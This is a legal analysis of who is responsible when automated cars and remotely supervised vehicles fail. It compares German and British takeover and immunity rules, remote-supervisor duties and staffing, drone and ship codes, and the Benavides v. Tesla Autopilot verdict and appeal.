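Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the person in the driving seat more than German law does. She is a "user-in-charge" while an authorised system is engaged and she is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. During that time, she commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives.

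The person in the driving seat can stop watching the road because a car gets authorisation only if it passes a "self-driving test". Under Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, and "autonomously" means without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The government must also set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

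In other respects the Act treats her as the driver. She can still be guilty of an offence if she is drunk or unlicensed. If she climbs into the back, she keeps a driver's obligations until somebody replaces her or the system disengages, so Wang could not have escaped responsibility in Britain by moving to the passenger seat. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make the system work in places or circumstances where it isn't authorised. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if she gets out and leaves the car there.

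A takeover request is the only signal from the road or the car that ends the driver's immunity, and she remains immune until the transition period has run out. Under the Act, the conditions of each car's authorisation set the length of that period. A British driver who takes over in the ninth second of a ten-second period has therefore complied with the law, whereas a German driver might have to explain the delay. If the British driver never responds, the car must still deal safely with the situation, and she remains immune for an offence that results from its failure to do so in the way its authorisation requires.

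The Act also covers a bad handover. Suppose the car drives too close to a lorry and returns control to Marta a second before the lorry brakes. She is immune if the offence stems from what the car did while it was driving, unless her driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances. A court would therefore have to judge how she drove in that one second, much as it judges a driver who faces a sudden emergency.

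To use the immunity, Marta has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired. If she argues instead that the car failed to stop itself properly after an unanswered request, she only needs enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Act also protects a driver who could not reasonably have known that the authorities had withdrawn her car's authorisation.

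While the car drives itself, the company behind it answers to the regulator for how it drives, as the law firm SHMA explains. The immunity covers offences and penalty charges but not compensation. Under a separate 2018 statute, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The Act largely follows a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Relying on human-factors research into passive monitoring and takeovers, the commissions concluded that a user-in-charge should be receptive to a clear request to take over but should not have to watch for problems, and they did not consider a car self-driving if it is safe only when somebody watches it.

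Motorists could not yet rely on any of this in 2026. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. In May 2026 the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still described a list of self-driving vehicles kept under the 2018 statute, which deals with insurance and does not give drivers immunity from prosecution.

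### An ambulance, a burst tyre and no request

The German and British rules differ most when something goes wrong and the car does not request a takeover. The following table applies both sets of rules to Marta on the motorway and assumes the British Act is fully in force.

| What happens | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance approaches with its siren on, and the car does not make way | She must take over once it is obvious that the car isn't responding | She is immune even if she does nothing |
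| A tyre bursts with a bang, and the car pulls to one side | She must probably take over without culpable hesitation | She is immune if she does nothing; if she takes over, she must drive with reasonable care |
| A tyre slowly loses pressure, with no sign that a person reading would notice | She has no duty to act | She is immune |

In Germany, the siren alone may not be enough to require Marta to take over. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to follow national traffic rules on responding to emergency vehicles, and allows it to move aside to form a corridor for them. Marta can therefore assume at first that the car will handle the ambulance, unless its instructions say otherwise. She can no longer assume this once the traffic around her has moved over and her car has not. If she missed all of this because she was listening to loud music through headphones, a court could find that she was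 not ready to perceive.

In Britain, she would commit no driving offence if she heard the siren, realised the car was blocking the ambulance and kept reading. Many people would think she had behaved badly. The company that answers for the car would have to explain to the regulator why the car neither moved nor prompted her to move it.

A burst tyre is more complicated because taking over may be the wrong response. The UN regulation classes a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe vehicle failure, which allows the car to begin an emergency stop immediately. If the car is already slowing in a straight line, a startled driver who grabs the wheel could make matters worse. The German Act nevertheless requires the driver to take over if the system is obviously no longer usable as intended. A sensible court would accept that a driver who spent a few seconds checking whether the system was controlling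 the car had not culpably delayed.

The British rule creates the opposite problem, because Marta is immune if she does nothing but may be liable for what follows if she takes the wheel to help and drives badly. The Act softens this by comparing her with a careful driver "in the circumstances", which would include a burst tyre and no warning, but a cautious lawyer might still advise her not to take the wheel.

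Neither set of rules excuses an earlier mistake. If the tyre burst because Marta had set off with it badly worn, a German court could treat that as negligence in itself. In Britain, the immunity covers how the car drives but not the condition of its tyres.

SAE International's definition of Level 3 is closer to the German rule, because the human is expected to react to an evident fault in the vehicle, such as broken suspension, even without a request to take over. A car can therefore meet SAE's definition and still fail the British test if its safety depends on somebody noticing such a fault.

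### If the request never comes

A takeover request is useful only if the system detects that it needs one. The UN regulation requires the system to check itself continuously and to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control. But a system that misclassifies the side of a white van as sky detects no fault, so it issues no request. Uber's software in Tempe predicted for several seconds that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way, and it sounded no alert until it was too late. A law that lets the driver stop monitoring until the system requests a takeover removes the human backup for these failures.

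Defenders of such a law reply that the system must handle the failure itself. If it does not, they say, the company is at fault for putting it on the road, and nobody should blame a person who was reading with the law's permission. This is convincing as a rule about blame, because blaming Marta for missing a silent failure would bring back the duty to watch that the law had removed.

Rules that require only readiness to take over are less convincing as a promise of safety. The UN regulation allows for the possibility that a system may not avoid every collision in conditions beyond those the regulation specifies, and may no longer meet the regulation's requirements after a severe failure. Some people will die in collisions that an attentive driver would have prevented. Legislators can accept this if the cars prevent more deaths than they cause, but whether they do depends on how strictly regulators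 test them before approval.

Germany's "obvious circumstances" clause would not help much with silent failures either, because a person who is reading won't notice them. It matters mainly for failures that she can hear or feel. Many of those, such as a burst tyre, endanger her, so she will probably act whatever the law requires. The clause does the most good when only other people are in danger, as when her car blocks the ambulance. A legislature could deal with that case by requiring users to respond to sirens, without leaving them to guess what else a court might later consider obvious.

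## Remote supervisors of vehicles, aircraft and ships

A Level 4 taxi does not need anyone inside to take over, but someone elsewhere may have to help when it gets stuck. Suppose Jan now looks after 20 such taxis from a control centre.

A remote supervisor of 20 autonomous taxis has only their cameras, microphones and alerts to go on. He cannot lean forward to see past a parked lorry or feel a taxi pull to one side. The picture reaches him slightly late, and his commands take time to reach the taxi. While he deals with one taxi, he is not looking at the other 19.

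A court would have to judge Jan by what a careful person would have noticed on his screens, even if a passer-by could have seen more. If no camera covered a child crouching by the rear bumper, Jan was not careless to miss her, though the company that placed the cameras may have been. He also has less time to act than a driver in the car, because both delays come on top of his reaction time.

### Driving, advising and monitoring

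How closely Jan has to watch depends on what he is doing for the taxi. In remote driving, he steers and brakes it himself. *Remote Driving*, a page by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes this as direct control from an external control centre. A remote driver has to watch the road as closely as Marta should have in her Level 2 car.

In remote advice, Jan responds to requests from a vehicle that still drives itself. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the taxi sends a request to cross a solid line to get past, he has to judge whether the way is clear, and refuse if he can't tell. He has no duty to watch the taxi before it sends the request, and if it hits a cyclist a kilometre later, his answer did not cause that collision.

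A supervisor monitoring a fleet of taxis watches a screen showing battery levels, faults and stopped vehicles. Nobody can watch 20 roads at once, so the supervisor's duty is to notice alerts, deal with the most urgent one first and recognise when several taxis report the same fault.

A supervisor can switch between advising and driving within a minute. Suppose Jan approves the manoeuvre, the taxi hesitates, and he steers it past the van himself. He is driving for those seconds, whatever his job title. Companies have a reason to describe as much of the work as possible as advice, so a court should look at what he actually controlled.

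### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) calls the remote supervisor the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. The supervisor must be a human who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle must be able to complete its journeys within an approved area without constant human monitoring.

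If the taxi could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data he needs to judge it. Jan must then assess the suggestion and approve it as soon as the taxi signals it, provided that the data allow him to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. He must also:

- switch off the automated driving without delay when the taxi signals that this is necessary
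- assess the taxi's reports on its own condition and take any safety measures they call for
- contact the passengers without delay after a safe stop.

Jan can also specify a manoeuvre himself. The taxi must check the manoeuvre and stop safely instead if it would endanger anyone. This protects people from Jan's mistakes, though he may become less careful after seeing the taxi catch a few.

All these duties begin with a signal or a safe stop. If the taxi fails without detecting the failure, Jan has no specific duty under the Act to find out. The case is harder if he happens to see on his screen that a taxi is heading for a crowd. The Act requires that he be able to switch it off at any time, and a court could well hold that ordinary negligence law required him to do so.

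The Act does not treat the remote supervisor as the driver, since the vehicle has none. The supervisor is therefore probably not subject to the German rule that makes drivers liable unless they prove that they took care, so an injured person would have to prove that the supervisor was careless. The vehicle's keeper remains liable even if not at fault.

The German ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Gesetze im Internet, 2022) requires a technical supervisor to have a degree or state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, as well as the manufacturer's training, a driving licence and a fairly clean driving record. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may use assistants who have at least three years' experience in the transport or motor trade. These assistants must train with the manufacturer every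 year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. The test seems closer to the work than an engineering degree, which does not teach people to decide quickly which stranded vehicle to deal with first.

Before letting a taxi leave a safe stop, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and whether it had to, and document the result. If the stationary taxi is endangering traffic, somebody must remove it from the road without delay, and the supervisor investigates afterwards.

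The rules are much stricter during testing. A company that tests driverless technology must show that a technical supervisor will be on site and monitor the vehicle constantly. The duty to watch therefore lasts until the authorities approve the vehicle for regular service, even if the company decides earlier that it works well. Few supervisors have reached that stage. In February 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom complained in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* that the move from trials to regular service was stalling in Germany.

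### A fifth of a second

A separate German ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), allows remote driving on approved routes from December 2025 to November 2030. The law firm CMS calls these vehicles a kind of hybrid between self-driving and conventional ones in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The remote driver is legally the driver for as long as she controls the vehicle or is required to control it, so she cannot end her responsibility by leaving the desk.

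She may drive only one vehicle at a time, at no more than 80 km/h. Under the ordinance, the time the picture takes to reach her screen and the time her command takes to reach the vehicle should also total no more than 0.2 seconds. At 80 km/h, the vehicle covers 4.4 metres in that time. On the same assumptions as in Marta's case, an alert driver in the vehicle would need about 69 metres to stop from that speed, so a remote driver would need about 73.

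If the delay grows, the control desk must calculate a lower speed, at which the vehicle travels no further during the longer delay:

*adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ actual delay in seconds*

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h must slow to 64 km/h. If the delay continues, the desk recalculates from the new speed, which gives 51 km/h and then 41 km/h. Read literally, the rule keeps slowing a vehicle until it is barely moving if its connection stays even slightly too slow.

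The desk must also display the current delay and the estimated stopping distance, which makes the driver safer but also easier to blame. If the screen showed a delay of half a second and she kept driving at 80, she had actual knowledge of the danger, and the stored data would help to prove it.

The ordinance requires checks on the remote driver instead of relying on her willpower to stay attentive. She takes a breath test before her shift, and the desk checks continuously that she is present and attentive. If her attention lapses, the desk warns her, and the vehicle stops if she does not respond. The vehicle must also bring itself to a safe stop if she leaves her seat or it loses the connection. She would rarely be at fault for a lost connection, since the keeper has to provide a stable one.

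The two German jobs compare as follows.

| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per person | No fixed number | One at a time |
| Response time | "As soon as" the vehicle signals, or "without delay"; no number of seconds | A limit on the connection's delay, but none on human reaction time |
| Records | Approved manoeuvres, commands and other data when the supervisor intervenes, and data on accidents, near misses and disruptions | Connection data for the whole drive, and other data from ten seconds before an incident to ten seconds after it |
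| Left to the keeper | How many supervisors to employ and how to rank requests | How many drivers are "sufficient", subject to the authority's approval |

In both cases, an injured person can obtain the relevant data from the keeper to pursue a claim.

### Britain licenses the company

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "no-user-in-charge" journey is one in which nobody in the vehicle has a driver's responsibilities. A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor this licensed oversight.

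Germany requires a qualified individual, whereas Britain mainly requires the operator to be a suitable company, one that is reputable, financially sound and able to do the job. The law commissions did not expect the operator's staff to watch every vehicle continuously, but the operator is responsible for detecting problems, so it cannot just wait for calls. If a taxi sat at a green light for ten minutes without sending an alert, a British operator would find it harder than a German supervisor to argue that it had nothing to respond to.

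The Act leaves staffing levels, response times and most record-keeping to regulations and to the terms of each licence.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Under Part 107 of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's rules, a commercial drone's pilot or a chain of observers must still keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless the agency grants a waiver, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Beyond Line of Sight*.

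The agency's proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. *Part 108*, a guide by the drone software company AirData, describes the existing rule as meant for individual remote pilots and the new one as meant for organisations. The new rule would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), compared with 55 pounds (25 kg) now. The drones would fly no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres) and take off from sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

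The company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for its flights as a whole and flight coordinators who oversee them as they happen. These roles would replace the licensed pilot for each flight. After a crash, investigators would therefore look first at the company's procedures. A flight coordinator who ignored an alert could still be negligent, but nobody could blame her for failing to see another aircraft 20 kilometres from her desk.

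The proposal would also change right-of-way rules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This would suit drone companies, whose equipment can detect a broadcast more reliably than the sound or sight of a distant aircraft. It would be harder on pilots of old light aircraft, who would have to avoid drones that may be too small to see in time. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

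Part 108 was not final on 3 December 2026, four days before the statutory deadline. A White House office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the substance of the text was not yet public, so the final terms on staffing, response times and records are unknown.

### A captain on land

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* describes the code as "goal-based". The goal is for these ships to be as safe as conventional ones. Codes of this type tend to let companies and national authorities decide how to achieve the goal, including how many people they need to supervise the ships remotely.

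The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Until then, the ships must comply with the existing mandatory conventions.

The code is more definite about responsibility. According to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026), the master, or captain, keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. This prevents a company from sending out a ship that no individual is responsible for. But the master may be asleep while a colleague watches the radar, and overall responsibility should not make him guilty of every lapse by the colleague. The English court convicted the captain of the *Solong* for his own failures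 on his own watch. To convict a master on land of the same crime, a prosecutor would have to show a comparable failure by the master himself, such as leaving one exhausted person in charge of six ships.

A remote supervisor of ships usually has more time than Jan. If a remote officer in charge of the *Solong* had been busy with another ship for five minutes after the radar picked up the tanker, he would still have had about half an hour to prevent the collision.

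### Twenty taxis and one supervisor

Suppose that each of Jan's 20 taxis needs his help once an hour, for two minutes. He is then busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If the requests come at random, a new one has a two-in-three chance of arriving while he is already helping another taxi.

The figures below come from a standard formula for queues, which assumes random, independent requests that each take exactly two minutes.

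| Taxis per supervisor | Busy minutes per hour | Share of requests that must wait | Average wait for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 3 | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 40 | 2 in 3 | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 50 | 5 in 6 | 5 minutes |

Adding five taxis to Jan's 20 raises his workload by a quarter but more than doubles the average wait. Real requests are also not independent. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights and all 20 taxis request help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes. Jan also can't make up for this by watching the taxis before they request help. Even if he spent all his time between requests watching them, he could look at each one for only a minute an hour.

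A driverless taxi parked in a quiet side street can wait two minutes for help without harming anybody. But suppose one stops across a junction and sends a help request while Jan, the remote supervisor, is guiding another taxi past a builder's skip. The stopped taxi waits three minutes, blocking an ambulance, and the patient in the ambulance dies.

Whether Jan is at fault depends on what was on his screen. If it listed two requests in order of arrival and didn't show that one of the taxis was blocking an ambulance, he had no reason to abandon the first. If it displayed a siren warning and he still dealt with the skip first, he made a poor choice and may be liable. He would be more clearly at fault if the taxi had waited because he was reading his phone.

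The German duty to approve a manoeuvre "as soon as" the taxi signals it is hard to apply when two taxis signal at once. It would make little sense to call Jan careless for not responding to both immediately. But the keeper has to guarantee that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, and the authority must withdraw permission for the service if nobody can approve manoeuvres or switch off the taxis when necessary. The patient's family would therefore do better to question why the keeper had nobody else on duty.

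The company could have worked out these waiting times before it hired Jan. If a second supervisor costs $40 an hour, that adds $2 an hour for each of the 20 taxis. With two people sharing the taxis, only about one request in six would have to wait, and the average wait would fall to a few seconds. That seems a small burden compared with the risk of blocking an ambulance. The family would still have to prove that a second supervisor would have saved the patient. Even with an immediate answer, the taxi would have needed two minutes of help, so the ambulance might have been late anyway.

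The company might reply that Jan accepted the job and never complained. A supervisor who knows he can't cope could be at fault for taking the job, as a surgeon is for starting an operation she can't perform. But the company has the records of every shift, while Jan sees only one at a time. If those records show taxis waiting for two minutes on average, month after month, the company can hardly claim that it did not know.

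## When manufacturers and employers should foresee inattention

Jan's employer could have calculated how long its taxis would wait, and the manufacturer of Marta's old car could have similarly calculated how often drivers would miss the car's mistakes. Suppose it sold 100,000 of these cars, and each travels 10,000 miles a year and makes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles on average. Together, the cars make 10,000 dangerous mistakes a year. If drivers catch four out of five, they miss 2,000. The manufacturer could be practically certain that some drivers would be looking away from the road when their cars made a mistake, even though it could not have predicted that Marta would be looking for a song when a van appeared.

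Marta's best evidence therefore also helps Paul's family against the manufacturer. If her lawyers show that almost no one can watch a reliable machine for hours, the company can hardly claim to be surprised that she stopped watching. That evidence can count against the company even if a court decides that it does not excuse Marta.

### Foreseeable misuse

Foreseeable misuse means using a product in a way its maker did not intend but should have expected. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective. A driver misuses a Level 2 system if she reads her messages while it steers or switches it on where the manual forbids it.

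A manufacturer is not liable for every misuse it can foresee. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla owners shared ways to trick Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor, such as propping an orange or a water bottle in the wheel. Tesla could foresee that some owners would do this. Whether it should have stopped them depends on how easily it could have done so and on which legal test the court applies.

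Florida, like many American states, has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

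The first test depends on what the public believes about a product, which advertising can change. A manufacturer that sells a system as "Autopilot" may therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that sells the same equipment as "lane assistance". Oddly, a car that everyone knows fails to brake for parked vehicles may pass the test, because nobody expects it to brake for them.

The risk-utility test applies something like Hand's formula to the designer. On the invented figures used earlier, a car makes an average of 1.5 dangerous mistakes over its 150,000-mile life, and each one the driver fails to catch costs $500,000. If a camera that tracks the driver's eyes raises her chance of catching each mistake by one percentage point, it saves an average of $7,500 over the car's life. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that a $200 camera was too great a burden. The camera is a one-time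 expense, unlike the effort Marta has to make on every mile.

### When two people are careless

Manufacturers often argue that the driver's carelessness was the real cause. Courts sometimes excuse an earlier wrongdoer because of what somebody else did later, but generally only if the later conduct was hard to foresee. If a hotel leaves its swimming pool unfenced and a child falls in while her father is asleep, the father's lapse doesn't excuse the hotel, because pool fences are meant partly to protect children whose parents fall asleep.

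The same reasoning applies when the alleged defect is that a car encourages its driver to stop watching. A court can find that both the design and the driver caused a death, and apply comparative fault, which divides responsibility for an injury among several parties, usually by percentage. The best-known example so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### George McGee's drive home

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. He was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight. Autopilot was on, with a limit of 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

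The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence at length. In it, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial.

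McGee could easily have avoided the crash. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph. With the reaction time and braking assumed for Marta, he would have needed about 316 feet to stop.

The driver knew his duty but, by his own account, misunderstood the system's limits. He testified that watching the road was his job even with Autopilot on, and that he knew the car would not stop for stop signs. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. He had never read the owner's manual, which warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. His statements just after the crash fit Tesla's version better. In those that Bloom quotes, he said he had dropped his phone, looked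 down and run the stop sign, and he did not mention expecting the car to stop.

In the three months McGee owned the car, it recorded 23 occasions when he ignored enough warnings to be locked out of Autopilot, which Tesla called a "strikeout". A driver could end a lockout immediately by putting the car in park and then back into drive, so McGee often pulled over, did this and continued. On average, he had Autopilot back after two and a half minutes. On his last drive, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another when he crashed.

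### The case against the car

The plaintiffs, Benavides's estate and Angulo, relied mainly on two experts: Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, and Mary Cummings, who testified about how drivers respond to automation. Tesla responded to each of the three main alleged defects.

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' case | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked outside its operational design domain | The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads. The car could tell what kind of road it was on, and General Motors already restricted its own system | In a Level 2 car, the driver decides where to use the system |
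| Weak driver monitoring | The car sensed force on the wheel instead of watching the driver, and a lockout took minutes to clear | Other cars monitored drivers in the same way in 2019, and a manufacturer need not make a car foolproof |
| No alert or emergency braking | The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake | The system was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked one, and no car sold in 2019 would have stopped |

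More broadly, Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Drivers dropped phones long before Autopilot existed, and others had run the same stop sign without it. Both experts conceded that he might have crashed in an ordinary car. Cummings had no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which Tesla said overrode the automatic braking, though the plaintiffs disputed this.

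Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a cause does not have to be the main one. The plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash, but they did not have to rule out every other explanation. She thought a jury could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent, and that he would probably have paid more attention if he had been steering.

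The lockout seems to me the plaintiffs' strongest point on causation.

Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, either because Autopilot would have been off that day or because McGee would have behaved better to avoid losing it. Tesla objected that a different rule would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended on 25 April. Bloom called this objection persuasive but left the question to the jury, and noted that Tesla had since adopted such a policy. The plaintiffs may not have needed a full week, because McGee had already struck out on that drive and a lockout that outlasted a brief stop would have left him steering.

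The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious, particularly given Tesla's publicity. Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself, a small share but still a lot of drivers in a large fleet.

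Under Florida law, people who did not read a warning usually cannot base a claim on its wording. Bloom let the claim proceed because the manual was available only on the car's screen, and a jury might find that Tesla had made it too hard to reach. The messages that appeared when a driver switched on automatic steering were no substitute for a warning, because they instructed him to keep his hands on the wheel without describing what might happen if he didn't.

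Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She also excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla had trained its customers poorly, because he had not explained what training they lacked or how it would have reduced the risk. She ruled that a reasonable jury could find the car defective, not that it was defective.

### A third of $129 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensatory damages, so Tesla was liable for 33% of them.

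| | Full amount | Tesla's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee's share of the compensation would have been about $86 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. The punitive damages were for Tesla's conduct alone, so the jury's division of fault did not reduce them.

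Jurors reach a figure like 33% without a formula. They compare how badly each party behaved and how much that contributed to the harm, and they do not have to give reasons. Who is suing also matters. Marquette's commentary points out that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury assigned Tesla no blame. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, had nothing to do with how McGee used his car. In many American states, a claimant who is more than half to blame recovers nothing, so a driver in McGee's position might lose a claim that a bystander would win.

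Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). After the verdict, it asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury, Electrek (2026) reported. She refused in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she held that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

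### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the parties' supporters were still filing briefs in July 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, sets out much of the case for reversal. Florida courts judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The Chamber argues that in 2019 ordinary buyers did not expect a car to restrict where they could use driver assistance, watch them with a camera or brake for hazards outside its lane. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will also sometimes brake for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. The Chamber warns that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for omitting others.

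Before the trial, the plaintiffs had argued that Tesla could have kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road, since its cars already used their location to limit their speed. They noted that General Motors had already confined its system to suitable roads, and that in 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers do the same. They also argued that Tesla knew drivers were misusing Autopilot but left it unchanged until 2023, partly because their driving supplied data for improving its software.

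The Chamber is probably right that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped for the Tahoe. That is a good answer to the claim about braking but a weak one to the other two. For those, the plaintiffs needed a car that would have given McGee less opportunity to become inattentive, even if it could not have rescued him at the junction. Tesla's better argument against them is that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway, and the Eleventh Circuit would have to decide whether the jury had enough evidence to reject it.

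The punitive award is more vulnerable. To win punitive damages in Florida, plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the carmaker showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because the plaintiffs before her had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have reduced it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This objection is not decisive, because a company can behave recklessly even if someone else was more to blame for the crash.

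The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict overturned or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the net compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If net compensation means only Tesla's share, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it means the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million, well above what was awarded. This part of the appeal may therefore depend on whether McGee's share counts.

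Electrek also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 and called its violations "willful" and "deliberate". The company had denied to the plaintiffs that certain crash data existed, but an outside researcher managed to recover it. According to Fortune, Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not withheld the evidence deliberately. People injured by an automated car often depend on its manufacturer for the best evidence of what happened.

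### Settlements without precedent

Tesla has since settled similar cases before a jury could decide them. In one, a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving system hit and killed Johna Story, 71, while she was directing traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway in 2023. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

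Another case concerned Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine on a Californian motorway at about 70 mph in February 2023 with Autopilot on. He died, and his brother was badly injured. The judge, who called the name "Autopilot" misleading, had allowed a claim that Tesla misrepresented the system. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled the case confidentially in September 2026.

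These settlements set no precedent. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which. The *Benavides* verdict does not bind other courts either, though it gives both sides an idea of what a jury might award. A published Eleventh Circuit ruling on Florida law would carry much more weight.

### The Autopilot recall

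Bloom's order records what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, concluded about foreseeable misuse. The agency found that many drivers in Autopilot crashes had braked or steered late or not at all, and that the car's warnings did not adequately keep their attention on driving. It said the controls on how people used the system were too weak for how much of the driving the system did. It also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

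In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. It did not agree with the analysis by the regulator, NHTSA, but sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role.

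The regulator treated those drivers' inattention as something the manufacturer had to design for. It did not decide whether the drivers were negligent, though most of them probably were. Tesla takes a different view of Level 2, in which the driver is responsible for using the system properly and the manufacturer need only tell him so.

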